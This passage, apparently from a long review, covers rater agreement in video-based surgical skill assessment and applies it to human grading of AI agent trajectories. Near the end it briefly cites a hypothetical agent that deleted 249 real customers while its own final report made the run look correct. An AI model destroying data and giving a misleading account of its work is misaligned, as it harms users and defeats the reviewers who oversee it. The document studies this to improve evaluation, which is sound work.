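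Agreement was higher in *Development of a valid and reliable pterygium surgery assessment scale*, in which 20 eye surgeons graded eight videos of surgery to remove a pterygium, a growth on the surface of the eye. They scored each step separately, and the ICCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Eight videos is a small sample, though, and the confidence interval for the lowest ICC runs from 0.65 to 0.97.

Most results lie in between. In *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* (Kramp, van Det and colleagues, 2015), seven surgeons and three senior trainees rated three gallbladder removals using OSATS, GOALS and a procedural scale that grades each step by how much help the trainee needed. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023), two surgeons rated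 robotic prostate removal on a simulator using five GEARS items. In *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?* (2024), nine faculty members rated operations on single-question scales. Two studies from 2026 cover endoscopy practice on a model (*A Novel ex vivo Snare Tip Soft Coagulation Model for Deliberate Self-Practice*) and setting up a surgical robot (*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*).

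| Study | Task and footage | Reviewers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti and colleagues | Laser treatment of kidney stones, 30 edited videos | 5 | Below 0.30 per item, below 0.001 overall |
| *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?* | Six operation videos | 9 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Olsen and colleagues | Simulated prostate removal, 45 clips of 5 minutes | 2 | 0.61 |
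| Kramp and colleagues | Gallbladder removal, 3 videos of 43, 51 and 83 minutes | 10 | GOALS 0.74, OSATS 0.78, procedural scale 0.84 |
| *A Novel ex vivo Snare Tip Soft Coagulation Model for Deliberate Self-Practice* | Endoscopy on a model, 31 hours of viewing in total | 7, with 3 per video | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* | Setting up a surgical robot, 12 videos | 3 | 0.91 |
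| *Development of a valid and reliable pterygium surgery assessment scale* | Pterygium removal, 8 videos | 20 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

Some of this spread comes from how the studies calculated reliability. The 0.91 for setting up the robot is the reliability of three reviewers' average score, which corresponds to about 0.77 for one reviewer. Olsen and colleagues label their 0.61 with the letter α, which probably means Cronbach's alpha. If so, it is the reliability of two surgeons' average score, and the figure for one surgeon would be about 0.44. Cronbach's alpha also ignores differences in severity, and one of the two surgeons tended to score the videos several points lower than the other on a scale from 5 to 25.

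In *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*, Groenier, Brummer and colleagues collected 491 reliability estimates from 247 papers, found in a search that ended in 2016. Half of the estimates for rating scales were correlations or Cronbach's alphas, which can be perfect even when two reviewers never give the same score. Only 14 papers had enough detail for pooling, so the pooled kappa of 0.78 is a poor guide to the rest.

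Newer studies have the same problem. A 2025 microsurgery study, *Artificial intelligence-integrated video analysis of vessel area changes and instrument motion*, reports Cronbach's alphas of 0.88 to 0.97 as inter-rater reliability. In *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak*, Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues (2025) graded 259 videos of surgeons joining the bile duct to the bowel, a stage that took about 38 minutes. A second grader scored a random 65 of the videos, and the team compared the two graders by rank correlation. Rank correlation can't show whether one grader is harsher, which matters here because the team later divided the operations at a score of 21.

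The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons in the United States, ran a larger pilot in which 274 surgeons submitted videos and graded one another's, mainly with OSATS. In *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment*, Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues (2023) report that 74 percent of participants expected the feedback to help their practice, but they give no measure of inter-rater reliability. They write that reliability and rater training will need assessing if the assessments are used for higher-stakes decisions.

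### The range of skill on screen

Reviewers can disagree widely about a single operation even when the ICC is fairly high. Kramp and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.74 for GOALS, but their reviewers' scores for the most experienced trainee ranged from 35 to 100 percent of the scale. The ICC was still this high because the three trainees differed so much in skill. One was a beginner, one was intermediate, and one was almost ready to operate alone.

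By a rough calculation, leaving out the beginner's video would lower the ICC from 0.74 to about 0.35. The median GOALS scores for the three videos were 12.5, 53.8 and 72.5 percent. If those medians are the videos' true quality, the variance between videos is about 943, and an ICC of 0.74 implies an error variance of about 331, because 943/(943 + 331) = 0.74. Without the beginner, the variance between videos falls to about 175. If the error variance stays the same, the ICC becomes 175/(175 + 331), or 0.35. Three videos are too few for a precise estimate, but the ICC for telling an intermediate trainee from a nearly competent one is probably closer to 0.35 than to 0.74.

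Every operator in the ureteroscopy videos was a resident, so a narrow range of skill may also have lowered the ureteroscopy figures. But the residents ranged from the second to the sixth year of training, and they were unlikely to be equally skilled.

### What the camera shows

The camera's position is a more likely explanation for the ureteroscopy result. In keyhole surgery, a separate camera films the instruments. In ureteroscopy, the camera is at the tip of the trainee's instrument, so the video shows the stone and the inside of the kidney but not the trainee's hands. Conti and colleagues had already limited their scale to items that a reviewer could judge from the video. The specialists still did not agree, and the researchers concluded that video of this operation does not appear to be a reliable basis for assessing residents.

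A simple camera can be enough for surgeons to rate other operations consistently. Al-Hubaishi, Hillier and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based assessment (VBA) of an open, simulated orthopedic surgical procedure*, used one overhead camera to film four residents operating on cadavers, and five surgeons rated the videos with an ICC of 0.83. With so few residents, the ICC could easily have been much higher or lower.

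Kramp and colleagues put microphones on the trainee and the supervisor, subtitled their conversation, and marked every stretch in which the supervisor took over an instrument. These additions gave reviewers some evidence of how independently the trainee worked, which ordinary video lacks, but they also complicate the comparison between rubrics.

### Global and procedure-specific rubrics

Reviewers agreed more closely on the procedural scale (0.84) than on the two global scales, OSATS (0.78) and GOALS (0.74). But the procedural scale grades how much help the trainee needed, and labels in the videos showed when the supervisor helped. Reviewers may have agreed partly because they could all see the supervisor's judgment of when help was needed. Kramp and colleagues thought this unlikely, because six scrub nurses who rated the same videos agreed about as well on the global scales as on the procedural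 one. That argument is weak, since the nurses saw the same labels whichever scale they used, and the labels could have affected their global ratings too, as both global scales have an item on autonomy or the use of assistants.

Other evidence also supports specific rubrics. In the papers that Groenier and colleagues reviewed, checklists reached 0.90 more often than rating scales, and the one-question scales have some of the lowest figures in the table above. Kramp and colleagues blame the wording of the global scales, whose descriptions depend on words such as "frequently" and "inappropriate" and, as in GEARS, are missing for scores of 2 and 4. Their item-level results suggest that some qualities are simply harder to agree on. Among surgeons and trainees, the GOALS item for efficiency had an ICC of 0.87, while depth perception and tissue handling each had 0.49.

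Splitting an operation into steps does not remove this difficulty. On the procedural scale, the ICC was 0.86 for taking the gallbladder out of the abdomen but 0.50 for dissecting Calot's triangle, the hardest part of the operation, where the surgeon has to identify the duct and artery before cutting them. The consistency ICC, which ignores differences in how strict reviewers are overall, was 0.63 for the same step, so part of the disagreement came from some reviewers being stricter than others. The rest may have come from reviewers attending to different things, since a difficult dissection involves several skills at once and reviewers give it a single score.

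Counting events doesn't guarantee that reviewers will agree, either. In the endoscopy study, participants had to touch targets on a model with the tip of an instrument. The ICC was 0.82 for the number of correct hits, 0.71 for the number of incorrect hits, and 0.74 for reviewers' overall impression of tip control. The intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain, but reviewers agreed at most slightly more on error counts than on their overall impression.

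### Video anchors in place of training

Reviewers given a written description such as "many uncertain movements" must each imagine what that looks like. Patnaik, Anton and Stefanidis (2020), in *A video anchored rating scale leads to high inter-rater reliability*, gave reviewers example videos. They started from a 23-item tool for grading keyhole suturing, in which reviewers judge eight criteria by marking a point on a line from 0 to 100. For each of these criteria, an expert surgeon approved three clips of under a minute, showing poor, average and excellent work. A research assistant added captions explaining the manoeuvres. A reviewer grading needle handling could watch the three clips and judge where the new performance fell among them.

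Eleven people used this tool to grade 15 suturing videos of up to ten minutes each, filmed during practice on pigs. Three were surgeons, four were students, and the other four were mostly residents and research fellows. None had training in the tool. The ICC for the average of all eleven was 0.98. That implies about 0.82 for a single reviewer, which is close to the reported average correlation of 0.80 between individuals. The ICC for the surgeons as a group was 0.94, compared with 0.69 for expert reviewers in an earlier study of the same tool without the clips.

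The clips probably work because they contain much of what a training session would. Frame-of-reference training, the form of training with the best record in other fields, shows reviewers examples of what each score looks like. With video anchors, reviewers have such examples available the whole time they are grading.

It is uncertain how much the clips added. Patnaik and colleagues note that the comparison with their earlier study is indirect and that the two versions still need to be tested head to head. They also chose the 15 videos to cover the full range of ability, three from each of five bands of an objective score. That score depends heavily on how long the task took, so reviewers could have agreed fairly well just by noticing who was slow. Even with the clips, some groups of reviewers were more consistent than others. If the group figures are for averaged ratings, as the overall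 figure is, the students' 0.84 means about 0.57 for a single student, compared with about 0.84 for a single surgeon.

### Training reviewers

Direct tests of rater training have been disappointing, mostly because they are small. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to either a seven-minute frame-of-reference training video or no training before they graded trainees tying sutures. On a scale adapted from OSATS, the trained surgeons had an ICC of 0.71 and the untrained surgeons 0.61, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes a study of eight surgeons in which the untrained group had the higher reliability, 0.80 against 0.71. In another study, of 44 surgeons, accuracy was 80 percent after a short session and 88 percent after a more immersive one, a difference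 that could be chance. These results are compatible with training having either no benefit or a useful one.

Some teams train reviewers until they agree. For *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics*, two bowel surgeons spent eight hours in online meetings studying the scoring rules. They then scored practice videos independently until they agreed on at least 80 percent of judgments, before grading the study's videos. This is sensible preparation for a trial, but we shouldn't expect two surgeons picked from a hospital rota to grade as consistently as a pair trained this way.

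There is little evidence on how long the effect of training lasts. Maniar measured agreement again after a delay, but the trial had found no clear benefit from training, so it cannot show how quickly a benefit fades. In the study by Olsen and colleagues, two surgeons graded practice videos and discussed them until they agreed on the level, yet one was still several points harsher than the other over the 45 clips that followed. The study did not measure their agreement at the end of training, so the gap may have opened later or may never have closed.

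Published studies also make it hard to compare trained with untrained reviewers. In 64 percent of papers, Groenier and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had any training. Of the nine studies that Grüter and colleagues rated highest for validity, only one earned full marks for training its reviewers and analysing their responses.

### Whether experts share a standard

Surgeons may agree closely because years of practice give them a common idea of good work. Some results fit this explanation. The reviewers in the gallbladder study came from four surgical departments, and their absolute-agreement and consistency ICCs for OSATS were almost the same, 0.78 and 0.79, which means they were about equally strict, at least after the short calibration session they all attended.

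Other results suggest that reviewers don't share a standard. *Tools for measuring technical skills during gynaecologic surgery* lists an index of vaginal surgery skills with a reliability of 0.82 when the same reviewer repeated the grading, but only 0.53 between different reviewers. If both figures are shares of the variance in the same scores, about 18 percent of the variance comes from individual reviewers grading inconsistently and another 29 percent from stable differences between reviewers. Each reviewer seems to have kept to their own standard. The two surgeons who graded prostate removals look similar, since one graded more harshly than the other even after they had agreed on the level.

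The scrub nurses agreed with one another more than the surgeons did, with higher ICCs on all three scales: 0.91 for OSATS, 0.85 for GOALS and 0.87 for the procedural scale. This also counts against the idea that agreement comes from the experience of performing operations. The nurses' grades were close enough to the surgeons' that pooling the two groups gave higher ICCs than the surgeons had alone. Six nurses and three videos are too small a sample to prove much, and nurses who assist at operations every week may well have absorbed the surgeons' standard. Still, the simplest explanation is that anyone who knows the setting can tell a beginner who needs constant rescuing from a nearly qualified surgeon.

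A shared standard therefore explains less of surgeons' agreement than it seems to. People agree when the differences are large and visible and the rubric directs them to the same features, so surgeons may agree without having the same idea of excellence. Kramp and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewers who disagree about Calot's triangle are all right, because each has noticed a different aspect of the work. If so, a second reviewer would provide a fuller picture as well as a more reliable average.

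A broader analysis weakly supports this. *Use of generalizability theory for exploring reliability* pooled 39 studies of medical and surgical skill and found that 44 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between the people being graded. Other sources of variance include the reviewer, the task and the occasion. These are hard to separate because each performance was assessed only about 1.1 times on average.

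### What carries over to agent trajectories

None of these reviewers graded an AI agent, so any advice for agents is an inference. The advice to use specific rubrics is the safest, because vague words are hard to apply consistently in any field. In the customer-file example, a reviewer asked whether the agent "worked carefully" must first decide what counts as careful, but can check whether it left the original file unchanged by looking at step 3. The result for Calot's triangle suggests that tailoring an item to the task may not be enough. "Diagnosed the fault well" is specific to debugging, but it may produce no more agreement than a global scale if reviewers have different ideas of a good diagnosis.

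Anchored examples are also reasonable to borrow. A team could attach two or three excerpts from real trajectories to each score, with a note explaining why an experienced engineer gave that score. This would be inexpensive, and new reviewers could start without a training session. Whether it would work for long trajectories is unknown. The suturing clips lasted under a minute and illustrated tasks of ten minutes at most, while a ten-step excerpt may poorly illustrate what "average" means for a run of four hundred steps. Anchors may also help reviewers less with locating errors than with scoring quality, because an example can show what a serious mistake looks like but not where to find one in the trajectory.

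In the ureteroscopy study, five specialists could not agree when the record left out much of what they would normally watch. More speculatively, reviewers of agents might have similar trouble when a trajectory leaves out the contents of the files the agent changed, and a better rubric would not supply the missing evidence. A simple test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same runs, one group with the file contents and one without, and compare how closely the reviewers within each group agree.

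## Whether crowds of non-experts can replace surgeons

The scrub nurses who graded gallbladder removals as consistently as surgeons had watched many operations. Crowd workers usually have not, but they are numerous, cheap and fast. For *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)*, Chen, White and colleagues collected 501 responses in five days from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Responses from ten surgeons took 28 days.

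### Simple tasks and short videos

The early studies mostly used dry-lab exercises, in which surgeons practise on pegs, blocks or artificial tissue. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (2015), White, Kowalewski and colleagues filmed 49 surgeons doing two robotic exercises. About 30 crowd workers and three experts graded each video with GEARS. Cronbach's alpha between the two groups' average scores was 0.84 for one exercise and 0.92 for the other.

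*Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (Deal, Lendvay and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.78 between crowd and expert ratings of 21 clips of interns practising keyhole skills. The crowd supplied 662 ratings in about 19 hours, while six faculty surgeons took ten days to supply 126. The surgeons' ratings were not a very reliable standard, since agreement among the surgeons was only 0.55 (Krippendorff's alpha).

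Even a handful of novices can grade some surgical exercises much as surgeons do. In *Video assessment of laparoscopic skills by novices and experts* (2017), four novices and four surgeons graded 59 videos of a suturing exercise, and the intraclass correlation between the two groups was 0.91. The novices said they had to watch about 14 videos before they could grade with confidence, while the surgeons said they needed eight or nine.

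*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, by Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, tested crowd grading on surgery in living tissue rather than on peg tasks. Twelve surgeons, from trainees to faculty, sewed up pigs' bladders with a surgical robot. Seven experts and 50 crowd workers graded each video, and the workers earned 75 cents per rating. A worker's rating counted only if they picked the better of two practice videos and passed an attention check, which 487 of the 600 did. The crowd's ratings cost $450 in total and took under five hours to collect, while the experts took 14 days. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.95.

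Despite that correlation, the crowd's average score was higher than the experts' for all twelve videos, by 3.7 points on average on a scale from 5 to 25. The gap was widest for the weakest performance, which the experts scored at 9.0 and the crowd at 15.5. With a pass mark of 15, the experts would have failed four of the twelve surgeons, while the crowd would have failed none.

Operations on patients gave a similar result. Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring to Improve*, collected 76 clips of robotic prostate removals by 12 practising surgeons. The crowd's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of fellow surgeons, and the two groups agreed about who ranked lowest. But the crowd's scores for the 12 surgeons ranged only from 19.2 to 20.9, while the fellow surgeons' scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7. A hospital could use such a crowd to choose whose videos an expert should watch first,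 but not to judge whether a surgeon is good enough.

Most of the favourable evidence comes from one network of researchers. Thomas Lendvay co-wrote all of these studies except the one with four novices. He and two colleagues later held shares in C-SATS, a company that sells crowd ratings of surgery. Holst and colleagues state that they gathered their data before the company existed. Lendvay also helped write up two experiments, described below, that found a bias in crowd ratings.

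### The oesophagectomy study

Ketel and colleagues tested the crowd on a much harder operation, the keyhole removal of the oesophagus. They randomly chose eight recordings, averaging three and a half hours, of operations by a team of four consultant surgeons. Two came from each of four stages of the team's experience, ranging from its first 25 such operations to those after its 200th.

The researchers cut each recording into eight clips, one per phase and each up to ten minutes long, for a total of 64 clips. Two experts and an average of 31 crowd workers graded each clip on four GOALS items, for a total score between 4 and 20. The workers had watched a training video and compared a strong and a weak performance of a dry-lab exercise. The same two experts also watched the full operation and graded it with the procedure-specific tool.

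The crowd watched more than 330 hours of clips in under two days. The nine experts took three and a half months to watch about 21 hours of clips and 51 hours of full-length video.

| | Experts' clip scores | Crowd's clip scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.34 | 14.34 |
| Lowest and highest clip | 7.50 and 19.50 | 12.84 and 15.63 |
| Correlation with experts' full-length scores, 8 operations | 0.76 (0.12 to 0.95) | 0.19 (−0.59 to 0.79) |
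| Correlation with experts' full-length scores, 64 phases | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.63) | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26) |
| Correlation with blood loss, 8 operations | −0.81 (−0.97 to −0.14) | −0.39 (−0.88 to 0.52) |

This crowd gave almost every clip a middling score, including clips that the experts thought very good or very bad, but it was not lenient on average. Part of the difference in range is noise, because the average of two people's scores varies more by chance than the average of 31. But noise can't explain why the experts' scores tracked blood loss and the full-length scores better than the crowd's did.

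The ICC between crowd and expert scores was 0.18 per clip and 0.42 per operation. These figures measure the reliability of the two groups' average score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ICC for either group's score alone would be about 0.10 per clip and 0.27 per operation.

With only eight operations, the interval around 0.42 runs from −1.63 to 0.88, so it is compatible with anything from no agreement to close agreement. The interval around 0.18 runs from −0.35 to 0.50, so even its upper end is below the 0.7 that Ketel and colleagues set as acceptable. But that interval is probably too narrow, because the 64 clips show only eight operations and four surgeons.

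The difference between 0.76 and 0.19 is hard to interpret. The two intervals mostly overlap, and the experts had an advantage because their clip scores were compared with full-length scores from the same two people. Different pairs graded different operations, so a harsh pair would give its operations low scores on both the clips and the full recordings, raising the correlation for reasons unrelated to skill. Blood loss is a fairer test because neither group supplied it. The experts did better on that too, but again with only eight operations.

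Neither group's scores rose clearly with the team's experience. Ketel and colleagues conclude that GOALS may be too general for such a complex operation, and that the operation may be too difficult for laypeople to assess.

The 0.76 correlation also matters when experts are available but have little time. The experts spent less than half as long on the clips as on the full recordings, but ranked the operations in a broadly similar order. Ketel and colleagues suggest that experts could screen operations with clips and watch a full recording only when a score is worrying. They add that they couldn't separate the effect of the clips from that of the rubric, because both changed at once. The true correlation could also be as low as 0.12.

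### Prostatectomy and cataract surgery

In Olsen and colleagues' study of simulated prostatectomies, the crowd was 149 unpaid volunteers from a Danish panel of patients who help with research. Their median age was 65, and each graded ten five-minute clips. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.29, compared with 0.61 for the two surgeons. Olsen and colleagues also report a test–retest reliability of 0.39 for the volunteers. Nobody seems to have graded the same clip twice, so this figure probably measures how similar a surgeon's scores were across the three parts of the operation, not how consistently a volunteer repeated a grade.

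After each clip, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them. They said yes in 49 percent of ratings of novices, who had never performed a robotic operation, and in 52 percent of ratings of surgeons experienced in the operation shown. The 25 volunteers with a healthcare education were no closer than the rest to the scores surgeons gave, and if anything were slightly further away.

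Olsen and colleagues argue that earlier crowds succeeded because they only had to tell complete beginners from experts. The novices in their own study were trainee urologists who might soon learn the operation, which made the differences in skill smaller and the test more realistic. The clips may also have shown too little to judge skill, since the two trained surgeons could not reliably separate novices from the intermediate group either.

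In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery*, Paley, Grove and colleagues had five experts and more than 300 crowd workers grade 50 videos of surgeons ranging from first-year residents to attending physicians. The crowd ranked the surgeons much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.865 between the two groups' scores, but it consistently gave residents higher scores than the experts did, especially novices.

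The researchers then fitted an equation that predicted the experts' score from the crowd's score and the length of the video. In the 50 original videos, the equation explained 92 percent of the variance in expert scores. In 28 new videos, which followed residents through their first 180 operations, it explained 80 percent. The drop is normal for data that wasn't used to fit the equation, and 80 percent is still high.

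Most of that success seems to come from video length, which had a correlation of −0.927 with the expert score. Length alone accounts for 86 percent of the variance in that score, while the score from the crowd of 300 people alone accounts for about 75 percent. Video length would still be a poor basis for grading, because a trainee who knew about the equation could raise their score by hurrying.

Students who had edited the cataract videos also graded them, and their grades were closer to the experts' than the crowd's were. Watching many operations may have taught them what an ordinary one looks like. A worker who has never seen eye surgery has no such standard and may be impressed by a slow, cautious novice.

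### Why more workers do not remove a shared error

Averaging cancels only independent errors. If every worker gives extra credit for the same irrelevant feature, the average contains that extra credit in full.

Suppose worker j's score for video i is

x_ij = q_i + s_i + e_ij

where q_i is the surgeon's skill, s_i is the effect of a cue that all the workers respond to, and e_ij is that worker's private error. Averaging k workers divides the variance of the private errors by k and leaves s_i untouched. If the cue has no connection with skill, then

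reliability of the average = (σ_q² + σ_s²) / (σ_q² + σ_s² + σ_e²/k)

correlation of the average with skill = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_s² + σ_e²/k)

Reliability only measures whether another crowd would give the same answer, so its numerator includes the cue's variance. The results below assume variances of 1 for skill, 3 for the cue and 12 for private error.

| Workers averaged | Reliability | Correlation with skill |
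|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The average of thirty workers is very reliable but mostly measures the cue, and adding another 970 workers barely improves it. A single expert who ignored the cue and had a private error variance of 1 would have a reliability of only 0.50 but a correlation with skill of 0.71.

Real crowds can be this reliable. The averages and standard deviations that Holst and colleagues publish imply a reliability of roughly 0.23 for one worker and about 0.92 for the average of 40 workers. That average was still several points too high because, as a group, the workers graded too leniently. If the 0.29 from the simulated prostatectomies describes a single volunteer, the average of 30 volunteers would also have a reliability of about 0.92, even though the volunteers could hardly tell novices from experienced surgeons.

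Speed is the only shared cue that researchers have tested directly. In *The effect of video playback speed on surgeon technical skill perception*, Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2020) varied only the playback speed of ten videos of people moving pegs, from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal. Forty workers graded each version. Each 0.4 increase in speed raised the score, on a scale from 4 to 20, by 0.72 points for videos of experts and 0.24 for videos of novices. Scores for depth perception, tissue handling and the use of both hands rose almost as fast as the score for efficiency, although the movements were identical. When asked, workers could usually tell that a video was running too fast.

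The effect was smaller in real robotic surgery. *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill* (Kelly, Heller and colleagues, 2020) used the first minute of 56 operations, split evenly between surgeons whom an earlier crowd had scored high and those it had scored low. Each increase of 0.8 in playback speed raised scores by 0.16 points for the higher group and 0.27 for the lower one, on a scale from 5 to 25. At the highest speed, the two groups looked about equally skilled. Even these small shifts could change a surgeon's rank, because most of the videos in the larger collection scored between 20 and 22.

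Neither experiment had surgeons grade the altered videos, so experts may share this bias. Speed is a sign of skill in many operations, as the cataract results show. A crowd that relies on speed will therefore look accurate as long as the fast surgeons are also the good ones, but it will overrate a fast, careless surgeon, whom a hospital would most want to find.

Screening workers for attention does not solve this, because attentive workers can be misled by the same cue as everyone else. A team could test for this by including videos in which the suspected cue suggests good work but the work is poor, or the reverse.

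### Questions that laypeople answer well

Crowds do better when the answer is visible and they have been told what to look for. In the ureteroscopy study by Conti and colleagues, 487 workers graded the trainees. Their scores correlated with the experts' on only one item, retrieving the stone (0.60), where a viewer can see whether the instrument gets hold of it. The experts hardly agreed with one another in that study, so the other items were not a fair test of the crowd.

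In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) taught workers to check one precaution in gallbladder removal. Before cutting anything, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to be sure which structures lead to the gallbladder. The workers watched a tutorial and then graded clips of a minute or less that ended as the surgeon cut or clipped something. On the 40 clips that five experts also graded, the two groups' grades had a correlation of 0.89.

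Both groups placed the same 16 clips among the best for technique, but in most of them the surgeon had not completed the precaution. A reviewer who inferred safety from smooth technique would have been wrong about most of these clips. The workers avoided that mistake because the researchers asked them about the precaution separately.

Crowds have more trouble with overall judgments. *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance* (Deal, Scully and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings of technique with ratings of overall performance for 32 operations by residents. For keyhole operations, the correlation between the two was 0.93 when the supervising surgeon gave both ratings and −0.06 when the crowd did. The surgeons had been in the operating room and knew the residents, so one general impression may have determined both of their ratings. Even so, the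 crowd's near-zero correlation suggests that the workers had no stable idea of what a good performance was.

### Lay and expert graders of AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given the same agent trajectories to laypeople and experts and compared their grades. Published studies generally use one kind of reviewer. In *RideWay* (2026), the reviewers were interns and employees whose jobs include data annotation. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) used nine graduate students, and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used two people who work in product operations at internet companies. In the LPS-BENCH study, Chen and colleagues used two coworkers with a background in agents and their safety. Because the tasks also differ, comparing agreement across these studies would reveal little about how expertise affects grading.

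*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) is less relevant than its title suggests, because its "trajectories" are the paths that software plans for a self-driving car. Its reviewers judged whether a path added a threat that an expert driver's path did not. Non-researchers were less consistent than researchers, but two of the researchers were also inconsistent at first, and the study attributes the difference to calibration with worked examples. Some apparent expertise may therefore be training that a team could give to anyone.

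There is better evidence that people judging AI answers rely on a shared cue. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public put questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. The researchers estimated a coefficient for each feature of an answer, which is positive if answers with more of that feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim they were attached to and 0.273 for irrelevant citations. Voters seem to have rewarded answers that looked well sourced without checking the sources, and adding more such voters would only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

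*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on answers to scientific questions, initially from 102 researchers who each had at least two publications and an hour of training. The researchers voted differently from the public. They favoured answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavoured those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). They also favoured longer answers, but less strongly than the public did (0.141 against 0.334).

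Expertise is one likely reason the two groups treated citations differently, but the questions and AI systems also differed, and SciArena removed most of the formatting from its answers. Both analyses are correlational. Voters comparing two answers also have a much shorter task than reviewers reading hundreds of steps.

Crowds can be lenient outside surgery too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of supportive conversations. Formal qualifications may not be enough to prevent such differences. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers' assessments of AI-written research reports depended on how well they knew the specific subject, even though nearly all of them had computer science backgrounds.

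The surgical results suggest dividing the work between laypeople and experts by question instead of by trajectory, though applying those results to agents is an inference. A layperson can judge whether an agent bought the requested item if the order page shows the product, the size and the delivery address. Other questions about the same run may need someone who understands how the task works.

| Task | A layperson can probably check | An expert should check |
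|---|---|---|
| Buying running shoes | Whether the order shows the right model, size and address | Whether the agent exposed the user's payment details |
| Fixing a bug | Whether the program now opens | Whether the change removed the cause or only hid the symptom |
| Summarising research | Whether every claim has a citation | Whether the cited papers support the claims |
| Removing duplicate customers | Whether the agent saved a new file | Whether the deletion rule removed real customers |

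Whether a trajectory needs an expert reviewer depends less on its length than on where the evidence is. A non-expert may be able to grade a 200-step shopping run from its final page, while a 10-step database change may need an expert from the first command.

If reviewers of a trajectory all rely on the same cue, it is most likely the agent's own final report. Thirty laypeople who trusted the exact figures in the customer-file report would all pass the run, even though the agent had deleted 249 real customers.

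## How far people agree when they grade agent trajectories

Six studies from 2026 report how far people agree when they grade the work of AI agents, and most of their main agreement coefficients lie between 0.75 and 0.87. These figures are limited evidence of how well people agree on runs of several hundred steps. They come from 15 reviewers in total, only 516 whole trajectories had more than one grader, and the two studies that state a step limit stopped their agents at 100 steps.

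In three of the studies, reviewers judged whole trajectories. Chen and colleagues, who built the LPS-BENCH safety test, had two reviewers label each run as safe, unsafe or failed to execute. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, had three experts decide whether agents had passed tasks such as reading figures off product photos and filling a shopping cart while the user changed plans. Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, asked two AI researchers what had gone wrong when agents operated a desktop computer.

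The other three studies were narrower. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), reviewers judged errors that a language model had already flagged. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they scored single turns. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a vocabulary for describing what agents do. Its two coders sorted sentences from research papers, so the result doesn't directly measure how far people agree when they read trajectories.

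| Study | Items and length | Reviewers | Question | Evidence supplied | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (LPS-BENCH) | 216 trajectories, length not stated | 2 | Safe, unsafe or failed to execute | Full record and a written safety criterion for each case | 97.2% raw |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 trajectories from agents that average 28 to 51 steps | 3 experts in tool-using agents | Pass or fail | Record, completion criteria and list of database changes | 89.3% raw, kappa 0.78 |
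| Li and colleagues | 185 trajectories of at most 100 steps | 2 PhD-level AI researchers | Which kinds of failure remained at the end | Full logs and the benchmark's own score | Kappa 0.75 for any control failure, 0.47 to 0.79 for single labels |
| Pisupati and colleagues | 15 trajectories | 3 data scientists | Whether a model's error flag was right | Full trajectory with the flags on screen | Alpha about 0.78 |
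| Wu and colleagues | 50 single turns | 3 professionals | Four quality scores per turn | Record up to that turn and a rubric for the task | Kappa 0.87 |
| Gao and colleagues (agent behaviour) | 20 sentences | 2 of the authors | Which of 10 actions, and which of 46 sub-actions | Sentence and codebook | Kappa 0.87 and 0.72 |

Chen and colleagues don't report kappa, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The sample contained 72 trajectories from each of three models, spread over nine kinds of risk. According to the study's automated evaluator, the share of cases in which the model behaved safely, averaged over the nine kinds, was about 79 percent for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6 percent for Qwen3-8B. If the sample matched those rates, about a third of the trajectories were safe. Chance agreement would then be about 56 percent and kappa about 0.94.

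That high kappa depends partly on which models were chosen. If two of the six disagreements were about Qwen3-8B, kappa for that model's 72 trajectories alone would be about 0.74, because almost all of them were unsafe. Mixing a model that is usually safe with two that are usually unsafe raises kappa, just as mixing experts with beginners raises the ICC in a surgical study.

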